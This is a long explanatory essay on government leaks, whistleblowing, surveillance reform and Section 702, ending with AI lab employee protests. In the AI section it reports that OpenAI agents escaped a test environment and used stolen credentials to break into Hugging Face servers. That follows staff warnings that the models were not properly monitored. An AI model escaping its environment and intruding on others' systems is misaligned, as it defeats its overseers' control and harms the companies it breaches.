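Ellsberg carried the first part of the Pentagon Papers out of RAND in a briefcase in October 1969, then spent many nights over the next eight months photocopying the rest, according to an oral history in the NZ Herald. The papers ran to about 7,000 pages, so he averaged about 30 a day. The copying was slow in large part because he had to do it in secret. When the Times reporter Neil Sheehan copied Ellsberg's set in 1971, he paid commercial copy shops and finished in the few days that Ellsberg was away on holiday.

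Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied two databases of military reports around the new year of 2010. Each took her about a week, and the downloads ran in the background while she did other work. Providence's *The Anarchism of Julian Assange* (2023) puts the totals at about 90,000 reports from Afghanistan and 400,000 from Iraq, which works out to roughly 35,000 a day. That is about a thousand times the number of pages Ellsberg copied per day, though a report and a page are different units.

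| | Ellsberg | Manning | Snowden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material given to publishers | Most of a 7,000-page study | More than 700,000 records | Tens of thousands of documents, by Greenwald's account |
| Time spent copying | About eight months | About a week for each war database and two weeks for diplomatic cables | Probably most of a year, alongside his job |
| First contact with the press to first publication | About three months | A few weeks | About six months |
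| Outcome | Judge dismissed the charges | 35-year sentence, later commuted | Charged but never tried |

Computer networks also gave more people access to classified material they could leak. The Pentagon made 15 copies of the study Ellsberg leaked, while thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors could use the databases Manning copied.

Slow copying had the advantage of giving the leaker time to read. Ellsberg knew the Pentagon Papers well enough to hold back four volumes. Manning could not have read a quarter of a million diplomatic cables in the two weeks she spent downloading them.

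### Why Manning leaked, and why she chose WikiLeaks

*Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013) is the fullest account of Manning's reasons. She read it to the military court when she pleaded guilty to some of the charges. She had an interest in impressing the judge, but the statement is detailed and includes several things that do not help her.

Chelsea Manning said she first copied the war reports as a backup for her work. In January 2010 she took them home on leave, and while a blizzard kept her at her aunt's house in Maryland, she began to think about releasing them. She had become depressed by the wars, in which she thought the army was obsessed with killing or capturing people on lists. She thought the reports could "spark a domestic debate" about foreign policy, and regarded most of them as harmless because such military information soon goes out of date.

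Manning tried newspapers first. A woman at the Washington Post spoke to her for about five minutes and said senior editors would have to see the material before deciding anything. Manning felt the woman did not take her seriously. She left a message on the New York Times's tip line and never heard back. She also thought of visiting Politico, but the weather was too bad. On February 3 she sent the reports to WikiLeaks, a website that published leaked documents, with a note suggesting that the site might need three to six months to work out how to release them safely.

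Later that month Manning sent WikiLeaks a cable about Iceland's banking dispute with Britain and the Netherlands, and the site published it within hours. She then sent a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters employees. Reuters had requested the video under the Freedom of Information Act without success. Manning was disturbed by what she called the crew's "bloodlust" and by their firing on a van whose occupants had stopped to help a wounded man. She had planned to give the video to Reuters, but the quick publication of the cable changed her mind.

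She complained to a superior about the 15 Iraqis detained over printed literature only in March, about a month after she had sent the war reports, so the complaint cannot explain that disclosure. She also sent WikiLeaks the papers on the detentions, her only disclosure that followed a failed internal complaint, but WikiLeaks wanted more information and did not publish them.

Her leak of the diplomatic cables, which she copied in March and April, is the hardest to defend. She believed in open diplomacy and thought some of the cables showed backdoor deals and apparently criminal conduct. But she admitted that they were the only material she was not "absolutely certain" could not harm the United States. She reassured herself by looking up the State Department's distribution label, which showed that many officials were allowed to read the cables, but that is weak evidence that publishing them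 was safe.

Manning's statement also supports part of Wilder's view that personal troubles contribute to leaking. She was lonely in Iraq and talked online almost every day with someone from WikiLeaks. She later described the friendship as artificial and more important to her than to him. She said nobody at WikiLeaks had pressed her for documents.

The army found Manning because she described the leaks in online chats in May 2010 to Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, who reported her. She pleaded guilty to ten counts and not guilty to 12 others (O'Brien 2013, *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry*). The judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy, the most serious charge, but convicted her of most of the rest, and in August 2013 sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017, saying it was disproportionate to what other leakers had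 received. She left prison that May, about seven years after her arrest.

### What WikiLeaks and SecureDrop changed

Ellsberg had depended on one reporter, Sheehan, whom he allowed to read the study but not copy it. Sheehan copied it anyway. The Intercept reports that Sheehan then told him the Times had not decided whether it was interested, even though reporters there were already drafting articles. Ellsberg learned the truth the day before publication.

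WikiLeaks, which Julian Assange founded with others in 2006, let leakers release material without first persuading a reporter to take it. Anyone could send it files through an online form, and it was willing to publish whole collections. This suited Manning, who had hundreds of thousands of reports that were hard to describe to a reporter over the phone.

Newspapers were still necessary. Manning worried that the American media would ignore anything WikiLeaks published, and WikiLeaks gave the war reports to the New York Times, the Guardian and Der Spiegel before releasing them. The Times ended up reporting on documents Manning had already offered it in a message nobody answered. She also had no control over what WikiLeaks did later. In September 2011, while she was in jail awaiting trial, it put the entire collection of cables online without removing names.

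SecureDrop is software that lets a source send files to a news organisation and exchange messages with its journalists without giving a name. The programmer Aaron Swartz and the journalist Kevin Poulsen developed the first version, which the New Yorker introduced in 2013. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American advocacy group, took over the software that year and still listed it among its projects in October 2026. Dozens of organisations have installed it. Unlike WikiLeaks, SecureDrop only delivers material, and editors at each organisation decide what to publish.

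Anonymity also makes an editor's job harder. When the managing editor of the Times asked how Sheehan knew the Pentagon Papers were real, Sheehan could answer that he knew the source. The paper still spent about three months checking the study against published books and its own archive. Editors who receive an anonymous file have to rely on such checks alone and cannot easily judge what the sender wants.

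Wilder calls the submission pages on news websites "leak bait", and thinks technology's greatest effect on spying and leaking has been to make opportunities easier to find. She is probably right about the opportunities, but nobody can say how many leaks the systems have caused, because outsiders never learn who used a system that works as intended. Recent American prosecutions mostly involve people accused of dealing directly with a journalist they knew, perhaps only because those people were easier to catch.

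### Do leaks weaken unjust organisations?

In *Conspiracy as Governance*, Assange (2006) argued that leaks could bring down authoritarian governments as well as inform voters. He reasoned that an unjust organisation makes enemies, so its leaders have to hide their plans, but they also need to share those plans with one another to act. In a passage quoted by the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, he wrote that leaks "induce fear and paranoia in its leadership and planning coterie". The leaders then tell their own people less. As a result, the organisation's thinking becomes less clear, it adapts more slowly and it becomes easier to replace, a loss Assange called a "secrecy tax". Open and just organisations have less to hide, so he expected leaks to hurt them less.

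On this theory, a leak can succeed even if the public never reads it, because it harms the organisation by creating distrust within it. Manning, by contrast, wanted Americans to read the reports and argue about the wars.

The American government's response to her leak fits the first part of the theory. In late 2010 the State Department cut the link through which military users had read its cables, and the Pentagon restricted the use of removable discs and drives. The next year the government ordered agencies to set up programmes to detect insider threats. Officials had widened access to information after the attacks of September 11, 2001, partly because agencies had failed to share what they knew, so restricting it again probably had a real drawback.

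There is much less evidence for the rest of Assange's theory. Agencies could watch their employees more closely instead of telling them less, and three years later Snowden still had access to an enormous range of files. The leaks also harmed officials who had done nothing wrong. An ambassador who writes candidly about a foreign minister needs discretion to do the job, and Duck of Minerva argues that discretion has value in good government. The theory gives no reason why leaks would hurt a dishonest office more than a merely candid one.

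Assange's theory also applies only where leaking is easy. It is usually hardest in the most repressive states, where leakers can expect much worse than a trial. WikiLeaks' most famous documents came from the United States, which is more open than the authoritarian governments he had in mind.

Events in 2026 support his prediction about fear but not his conclusion. In February Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security secretary, announced that her department had caught "another prolific leaker" and that a journalist was "down another source", according to Axios' *Trump admin crackdown on journalists' sources "chilling," press groups say* (2026). In November, Gosztola's *The Leak Investigations Will Continue Until Morale Improves* (2026) relayed a report in The Atlantic that Justice Department officials had discussed arresting journalists to find their sources. Gosztola is openly hostile to the administration,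 and The Atlantic relied on unnamed sources. Even if the report is accurate, it shows leaders turning their suspicion on the press and its sources, which could leave the public knowing less.

### Being identified

Ellsberg never expected to stay anonymous. So few people had the study that he assumed the FBI already knew who the source would be. A document on a large network has many more possible leakers, but the network can record who opened or printed it.

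Those records led investigators to Reality Winner, an NSA contractor. In May 2017 she printed a classified report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems and mailed it to The Intercept. She later said she believed the government was misleading the public. The Intercept showed officials a copy to check that it was real. According to the FBI, the NSA's records showed that six people had printed the report and that, of those six, only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer. Agents questioned and arrested her before the article appeared. In August 2018 a judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

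The Intercept already used SecureDrop, but sending the report that way would not have erased the NSA's record of who printed it. Submission systems protect communication between a source and a newsroom, though they don't affect the employer's records or stop a journalist from revealing too much while checking a story. *Journalists keep burning leakers* (2026), an opinion column, counts at least six cases in about a decade in which journalists unintentionally led investigators to a source.

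The case against Ian Brinksman, a CIA contractor, relies on similar records. The FBI arrested him in October 2026 and accused him of leaking classified reports to a journalist he was dating. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), investigators found that at most six people had visited the journalist's newsletter from the government building. They say Brinksman was the only person they identified who had opened all five classified reports and read all five matching articles. No court has tested these claims yet.

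Logs are useful only if someone examines them in time, and the NSA did not stop Snowden's downloads. But monitoring may slow copying down again. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider-threat division, copied secrets by hand, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. He gave a few dozen documents to an FBI agent he believed was a foreign official, and has pleaded guilty.

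### Being punished

US prosecutors have become much more willing to charge people who leak to the press. In the 1980s Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, became the first official convicted under the Espionage Act for giving information to the press, but prosecutors rarely used this precedent for the next two decades. Just Security counts eight such indictments under Obama. By October 2019 the first Trump administration had prosecuted seven officials for press leaks, four of them under the Act, according to The Intercept's *The Espionage Act Is Again Deployed Against a Government Official* (2019).

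Easy copying may have led to longer prison sentences. According to the same article, the Justice Department has usually sought the harshest penalties for people who hand over entire documents. Stephen Kim, who described a report to a journalist, received 13 months. Winner, who sent a single report, received almost five times as long, and Manning's original sentence was far longer than either.

The second Trump administration has continued these prosecutions. Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, faces up to ten years in prison on each of six counts, according to *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter* (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say he was angry about recent government activity, which could mean he had a grudge or a principled objection. In April 2026 the department charged Courtney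 Williams, a former army employee whose account of sexual harassment in a secret unit had appeared in a journalist's book. Prosecutors have also charged James Comey, the former FBI director, over a leak in 2016. His lawyers say he is innocent, but the case suggests that leakers may still be charged ten years later.

Investigators have also sought journalists' records. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, the Washington Post reporter in the Perez-Lugones case, and took her devices. She and the paper said this endangered her communications with more than 1,000 sources. A magistrate judge later stopped the FBI from examining the devices and said he would review the material himself, according to Newsmax's *Judge Orders Release in Leak Case Involving WashPost Reporter* (2026).

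By the end of July, the Justice Department had sent journalists or news outlets 15 subpoenas and other legal orders in 18 months, nearly all in leak investigations. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Leak hunting with legal orders* (2026) says this is more than under either of the other two administrations it has tracked. The department withdrew several, including some to the New York Times after a judge reportedly criticised its conduct. A reporter who received a document anonymously cannot name the source to a grand jury, so this pressure makes submission systems more valuable to sources, although the systems cannot stop employers from identifying sources through their own logs.

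## Have reforms after major leaks made secrecy more acceptable?

Reforms after the disclosures of the 1970s and 2013 probably made some secrets easier to defend, because judges and legislators now review activities that officials once approved alone. But surveys show no clear recovery of public trust, and there is little evidence about what intelligence staff think. Some of the main safeguards had also weakened by late 2026.

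### The Media burglary and the Church Committee

On the night of March 8, 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents. They mailed copies to newspapers and members of Congress, and the FBI never caught them. They were outsiders who had never promised to keep the files secret, but like Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers the same month, they thought the public was entitled to see what they took.

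One document encouraged agents to interview more dissenters, partly to make them think there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". Another contained an unexplained code word, COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for records about it, and in late 1973 he obtained the first papers on a secret FBI programme to disrupt political groups. In December 1974 Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on the antiwar movement inside the United States, which its charter did not allow.

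The Senate responded in January 1975 by setting up a committee of inquiry under Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee found that the NSA and its predecessors had secretly received copies of millions of international telegrams over three decades. The CIA had opened Americans' mail and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself.

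Congress had seldom asked about the intelligence agencies' secret work before the Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977. Committee members could see classified material and question the agencies regularly, so insiders had somewhere new to take a complaint. But most of what the committees learned stayed secret. They also depended on officials to tell them the truth, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration hid its arms sales to Iran from them.

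### A court for surveillance

Before 1978, presidents claimed the power to order wiretaps for national security without asking a judge. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of that year created the surveillance court that later approved the telephone programme. The government generally must show the court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court kept its orders secret and heard only the government's side, and the law did not cover most surveillance conducted abroad.

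The law also gave insiders a rule for judging their employer. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, worked in the office that prepared applications to the court. In 2004 he learned that some surveillance was bypassing it. He asked a former colleague on the Senate Judiciary Committee staff about the programme, but she would not discuss it. He then telephoned the New York Times, which revealed the programme in December 2005. FBI agents searched Tamm's home, but prosecutors never charged him.

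Tamm's job involved keeping lawful surveillance secret, but he objected when officials avoided the procedure that made it lawful. A reform can therefore make staff more willing to accept ordinary secrecy and less willing to accept a breach of the new rules.

In 2008 Congress kept parts of the programme by writing them into FISA as Section 702, which authorises the collection of foreigners' calls and emails that Snowden later described.

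### What changed after Snowden

In August 2013 President Obama appointed five outside experts, including a former deputy director of the CIA and three law professors, to review surveillance. Their report that December made 46 recommendations, including that the government stop storing Americans' telephone records itself.

Congress followed that advice in the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request those connected with a specific term, such as a telephone number. It could then obtain the records of that number's contacts and of their contacts, one step fewer than before. The NSA suspended the new system in early 2019, after technical faults had given the agency records it had no right to receive, and the legal authority expired in 2020. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the system had cost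 about $100 million and had given the FBI new information only twice.

Two other changes addressed Snowden's complaint about secret law more directly. Officials must review every significant opinion of the surveillance court and publish as much of it as they can. The court must appoint an outside adviser, called an amicus, when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate.

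At least one adviser appears to have changed the court's rules. Congress had expanded the use of Section 702 data to vet foreigners seeking to enter the United States. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes how an adviser warned the court about the risk of exposing Americans' identities, and limits on what the NSA could share followed. The post suggests the limits may be excessive, but an adviser who prompts such limits does more than make the court look respectable.

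The 2015 law left a lot secret, including the names of targets and most technical methods. It also made no major change to Section 702 or to the NSA's surveillance abroad under presidential orders. An adviser can argue against the government only after the government has brought a case, and outsiders usually cannot read the arguments at the time.

### Monitoring the people with access

While Congress and the courts were opening some surveillance rules to the public, the executive branch was watching insiders more closely. In October 2011, after Manning's disclosures, Obama issued Executive Order 13587. It told agencies with classified networks to set up programmes for detecting insider threats and created a task force to help them. Standards issued in 2012 required agencies to monitor what people do on classified networks, compare it with personnel and security records, and train employees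 to report suspicious behaviour by colleagues.

The order prohibits using these programmes to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing. But in 2013 the McClatchy newspapers reported on a Defense Department strategy paper that equated leaking with aiding the enemies of the United States. An employee trained on that basis might reasonably wonder how his security office would treat a lawful complaint.

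Agencies have also changed how they check people who already hold clearances. They used to reinvestigate these people every five or ten years, depending on clearance level. Under continuous vetting, computers now regularly search their criminal, financial and other records for new problems. The Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021.

Such a system can find an arrest or a large debt much sooner, but most of the principled leakers had neither, and no database records when someone comes to see a secret as illegitimate. Monitoring also doesn't help if nobody acts on what it finds. Jack Teixeira's superiors warned him twice about his interest in intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access.

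If staff think closer monitoring is meant to silence critics, it could also weaken their belief that the rules are legitimate. Tyler and Blader linked that belief to following the rules.

### Presidential Policy Directive 19

In October 2012 Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbids intelligence agencies to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing to a superior, an inspector general or certain other authorised recipients. It also forbids retaliation through an employee's security clearance, since intelligence officers who lose their clearance usually lose their career. Employees can ask an inspector general to review their case, and then appeal to a panel of three inspectors general from different agencies.

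The directive has several limits:

- It does not protect anyone who goes to the press.
- The appeal panel can only recommend a remedy to the head of the agency.
- It gives employees no right to sue.
- It protected contractors from losing their clearances in retaliation but not from being dismissed.

Congress wrote similar protections for employees into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018, too late for Snowden. The Daily Beast reported in February 2018 on an unpublished review of 190 retaliation claims at six intelligence agencies. Investigators had upheld only one, after 742 days. Some of the others were probably weak, but a success rate of about half a percent would persuade few employees that complaining is safe.

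The directive also protects disclosures on only a narrow range of subjects, including violations of law, gross waste, abuse of authority and dangers to the public. It therefore does little for an employee who objects to the secrecy of a lawful programme.

### Did trust recover?

Revelations and reforms came so close together in the 1970s that surveys can't separate their effects. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI fell from 84 percent in the mid-1960s to 37 percent in 1975, when the Church Committee was at work. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the share who trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time fell from 36 percent in 1974 to 29 percent in 1978, the year FISA passed, and 25 percent in 1980. It had risen to 44 percent by 1984, but the economy is a likelier reason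 than the surveillance court FISA created, which few people had heard of.

After the Snowden disclosures, many Americans evidently disliked the government's collection of telephone and internet data without rejecting the NSA itself. The Pew Research Center found that approval of the collection fell from 50 percent in July 2013 to 40 percent in January 2014, around the time Obama announced his first changes to it. About three in four people who had heard of those changes thought they would make little difference to privacy. Opinion of the NSA hardly changed in Pew's surveys, with 54 percent viewing it favourably in October 2013 and 51 percent in January 2015.

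These surveys are also poorly suited to predicting leaks, because the beliefs that matter most are those of people with access. The evidence about those beliefs is thin and indirect. In December 2013 former officials told the Washington Post that morale at the NSA had dropped because staff felt the White House had not defended them. That suggests many employees resented the criticism more than the secrecy. James Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, told the Daily Beast in February 2014 that the government should have been open about the telephone programme from the start. He argued that openness would have protected the programme, which he had not come to see as wrong.

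More recent evidence comes from the FBI, whose agents search Section 702 data for information about Americans. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the oversight board's staff found that agents followed the latest search rules 98.5 percent of the time, and worried that they had become reluctant to make even proper searches. This is good evidence that rules change conduct, but weaker evidence that agents accept them, since an agent who thinks a rule pointless but fears a reprimand will also comply.

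### Why counting leaks does not settle it

Greater legitimacy for secrecy might reduce the number of leaks, but that number also depends on how many people have access and how likely those who object are to act. In the invented example below, a million people at an agency have access at the start.

| | People with access | Share who object | Chance that an objector leaks | Expected leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
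| Before the reforms | 1,000,000 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Half the objectors persuaded, copying easier | 1,000,000 | 5% | 2 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Nobody persuaded, access cut and monitoring tightened | 800,000 | 10% | 1 in 20,000 | 4 |

The reforms succeed in the second row without reducing leaks, and leaks fall in the third although nobody has changed his mind.

All these conditions changed after 2013. The number of people cleared for classified information fell from more than 5.1 million in October 2013 to about 4.2 million two years later. Agencies installed more monitoring, and newsrooms installed SecureDrop. Political conflict also matters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies reported an average of 39 suspected leaks a year to the Justice Department under Obama, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018. This increase followed a change of president, with little change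 in surveillance law. The figures also depend on what agencies choose to report, so a new administration that is angrier about leaks can raise them even if leaking doesn't increase.

The content of leaks is a little more informative than their frequency. Reality Winner disclosed a report on Russian hacking, and Terry Albury, an FBI agent, disclosed rules on matters such as recruiting informants. Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer who gave hacking tools to WikiLeaks, acted out of anger at his colleagues and managers, according to prosecutors. None of these leaks revealed another programme like the collection of telephone records. The 2015 law may have removed that grievance, or a similar programme may exist undisclosed.

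### Section 702 in late 2026

The dispute over Section 702 shows how much the reforms still depend on trust in the people who hold the power. Section 702 lets agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The surveillance court approves general rules for up to a year, rather than a separate order for each person. The government estimated that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI can later search the collected messages, without a warrant, for Americans who were in contact with a target.

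Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that the FBI has admitted misusing its Section 702 surveillance powers to look for people involved in the January 6 attack on the Capitol and people arrested at the 2020 racial justice protests. Congress tightened the rules for searches in 2024. A House amendment requiring a warrant failed on a 212–212 tie, according to Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026).

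FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose 34 percent to 7,413 in 2025, which the intelligence director's office called a slight increase. The fall since 2022 is still very large, but the figures may not be fully comparable because the Justice Department has decided that using a certain filter on search results is itself a search. Earlier figures may leave some of these out.

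In the spring of 2026 Congress twice extended Section 702 for a few weeks while members argued about whether to require a warrant. A three-year renewal with moderate reforms looked possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting intelligence director, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). Pulte, a housing official, was known for using his post to attack people Trump saw as enemies. Democrats, including some close to the intelligence agencies, refused to renew the law while he was Trump's choice, and it lapsed on June 12.

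The rules for using the data did not weaken when Pulte was selected. These legislators had been willing to let officials keep a secret power until he was the one who would hold it. *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports a similar concern from AT&T's chief executive, John Stankey, who called for reform of the law and said people in a democracy should be able to believe that their government handles information appropriately.

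The lapse has not stopped collection, because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire. They expire on March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Jay Clayton, who became intelligence director after Pulte, testified in November that the number of communications collected had not fallen substantially, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order based on probable cause for each target whose communications it now collects under Section 702.

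Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January, possibly by adding it to the annual defence bill. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to do so. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) describes a letter from 27 groups opposing the plan, which would let Congress renew the power without a separate vote on a warrant. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge he had never felt so close to real reform.

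In early December 2026, the public still could not read the court order that keeps the collection going, which the court reportedly approved in March. In April, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish it within 15 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such orders often come out several months late, so the delay may be routine. But for most of 2026, voters following the debate on Section 702 could not find out how the court had most recently interpreted it. The 2015 law was supposed to fix a similar problem.

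### An oversight board with one member

The oversight board that found the telephone programme unlawful is meant to have five members from both parties, and needs three to conduct official business. In January 2025 Trump removed two of its Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, had already planned to leave, so Beth Williams, a Republican, became the only remaining member. The Record reports that the board cannot open or close projects without a quorum, although its staff can continue work already approved.

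LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 a district judge ruled their removal unlawful. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. It then put the appeal on hold to await a Supreme Court case about the president's power to dismiss members of another agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that a lawyer for the two argued before the appeals court in November 2026 that Congress had deliberately made the board independent of the president.

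The board's staff have continued to publish, and in an April 2026 report they largely praised Section 702 and warned that the FBI might now be searching the collected data for Americans too rarely. In 2023, when it had more members, the board had stressed the "significant privacy and civil liberties risks" of such searches (quoted in Tuccille, 2026, *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses*). Wyden and several civil liberties groups dismissed the new report as the work of a single Trump appointee.

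The change of emphasis may be justified, because the FBI was making far fewer searches by 2025. The staff have also criticised the FBI. PCLOB's *Events and Press* web page lists another staff report, which found the bureau's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacking in "rigor and clarity". But outsiders cannot inspect the classified files behind either report, so they have to rely on the board. A sceptic has less reason to accept the board's assurances when the president has removed the members most likely to disagree.

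## What have AI lab employees disclosed or protested so far?

Since 2024, well over a thousand employees of frontier labs have signed public warnings or protests about how their industry develops and uses AI, but only a handful of disclosures of confidential material are publicly known. Most of the employees objected to secrecy about risk or to the pace of development. None of the protests described here included a demand that a company release its models.

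### OpenAI in 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was unclear what they had leaked, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner was on a team studying how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

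The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had also written a memo about what he saw as OpenAI's terrible cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner maintains that the company really fired him for taking his security concerns to the board. If so, he was complaining that OpenAI protected its secrets too weakly, which is nearly the opposite of a principled leaker's complaint.

The next month Jan Leike, who had co-led the same team, resigned and publicly criticised OpenAI for underinvesting in the team's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Others who left may have felt less free to speak, because OpenAI's separation agreements included a promise not to disparage the company and terms that allowed it to take back a former employee's equity. After criticism, OpenAI dropped both and acknowledged that they were inappropriate, according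 to VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024). Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who kept quiet was satisfied or had agreed not to criticise the company.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter objected to secrecy about risk and said that confidentiality agreements prevented the signers from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they offered few details. One would expect this of people keeping their agreements, but it left readers unable to judge how serious the hidden risks were.

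Former staff later protested over control of OpenAI. Goldman reports in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that they told California's attorney general the company's conversion to a for-profit posed a "palpable threat" to its nonprofit mission.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The first large protest of 2026 was about how customers use AI. In February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signatories wanted their own employers to refuse the same uses. Nearly a thousand employees eventually signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

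Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, a concern the public knew nothing about. According to a New York Times report carried by DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

In July 2026, months after the emails, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in search of information they needed for the test.

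Reporters saw the messages, which are good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives received it. The claim that nothing changed depends on the workers' accounts, and nobody has shown that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times disclosed in its report that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

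This case comes closer than any other in this record to meeting the usual justification for leaking. The workers had no permission to speak to the press. If they also sent the emails, as the report implies, they had first warned the executives who could have acted. The information they revealed also matched their complaint. Their motives are harder to judge because the workers are anonymous.

Other OpenAI staff warned management and the board about internal security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, a UA.News article relaying an NDTV report based on five sources, says anyone with access to the source code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their work. Some employees feared that a foreign government could obtain these details. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights,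 elsewhere. Like Aschenbrenner, these employees wanted stronger protection for the company's secrets.

### Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

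The letter had 1,224 signatories the day after publication, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees.

A tally by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes, gives a lower share. Trask counted the names on the evening of publication and took the number of staff from LinkedIn.

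| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed | Number who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 3.3% | 350 |
| Google and DeepMind | 10,219 | 1.9% | 199 |
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 9.8% | 546 |
| All three | 26,259 | 4.2% | 1,095 |

Even 1,386 people would be only about 5 percent of this total, and some of them worked at companies Trask did not count, such as Meta. LinkedIn figures are rough, but Wang's guess is probably too high unless she meant only research staff.

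Signing the letter was not an act of defiance, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. The wording also let people sign without believing that a slowdown was needed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing. The letter therefore shows that worry about the pace of AI is common in the labs, but it is very little evidence of how many employees would break a rule because of it.

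### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, on September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

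Coxon wanted the companies to agree on a slower pace or a temporary ban on some advances in capability. He urged researchers elsewhere to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

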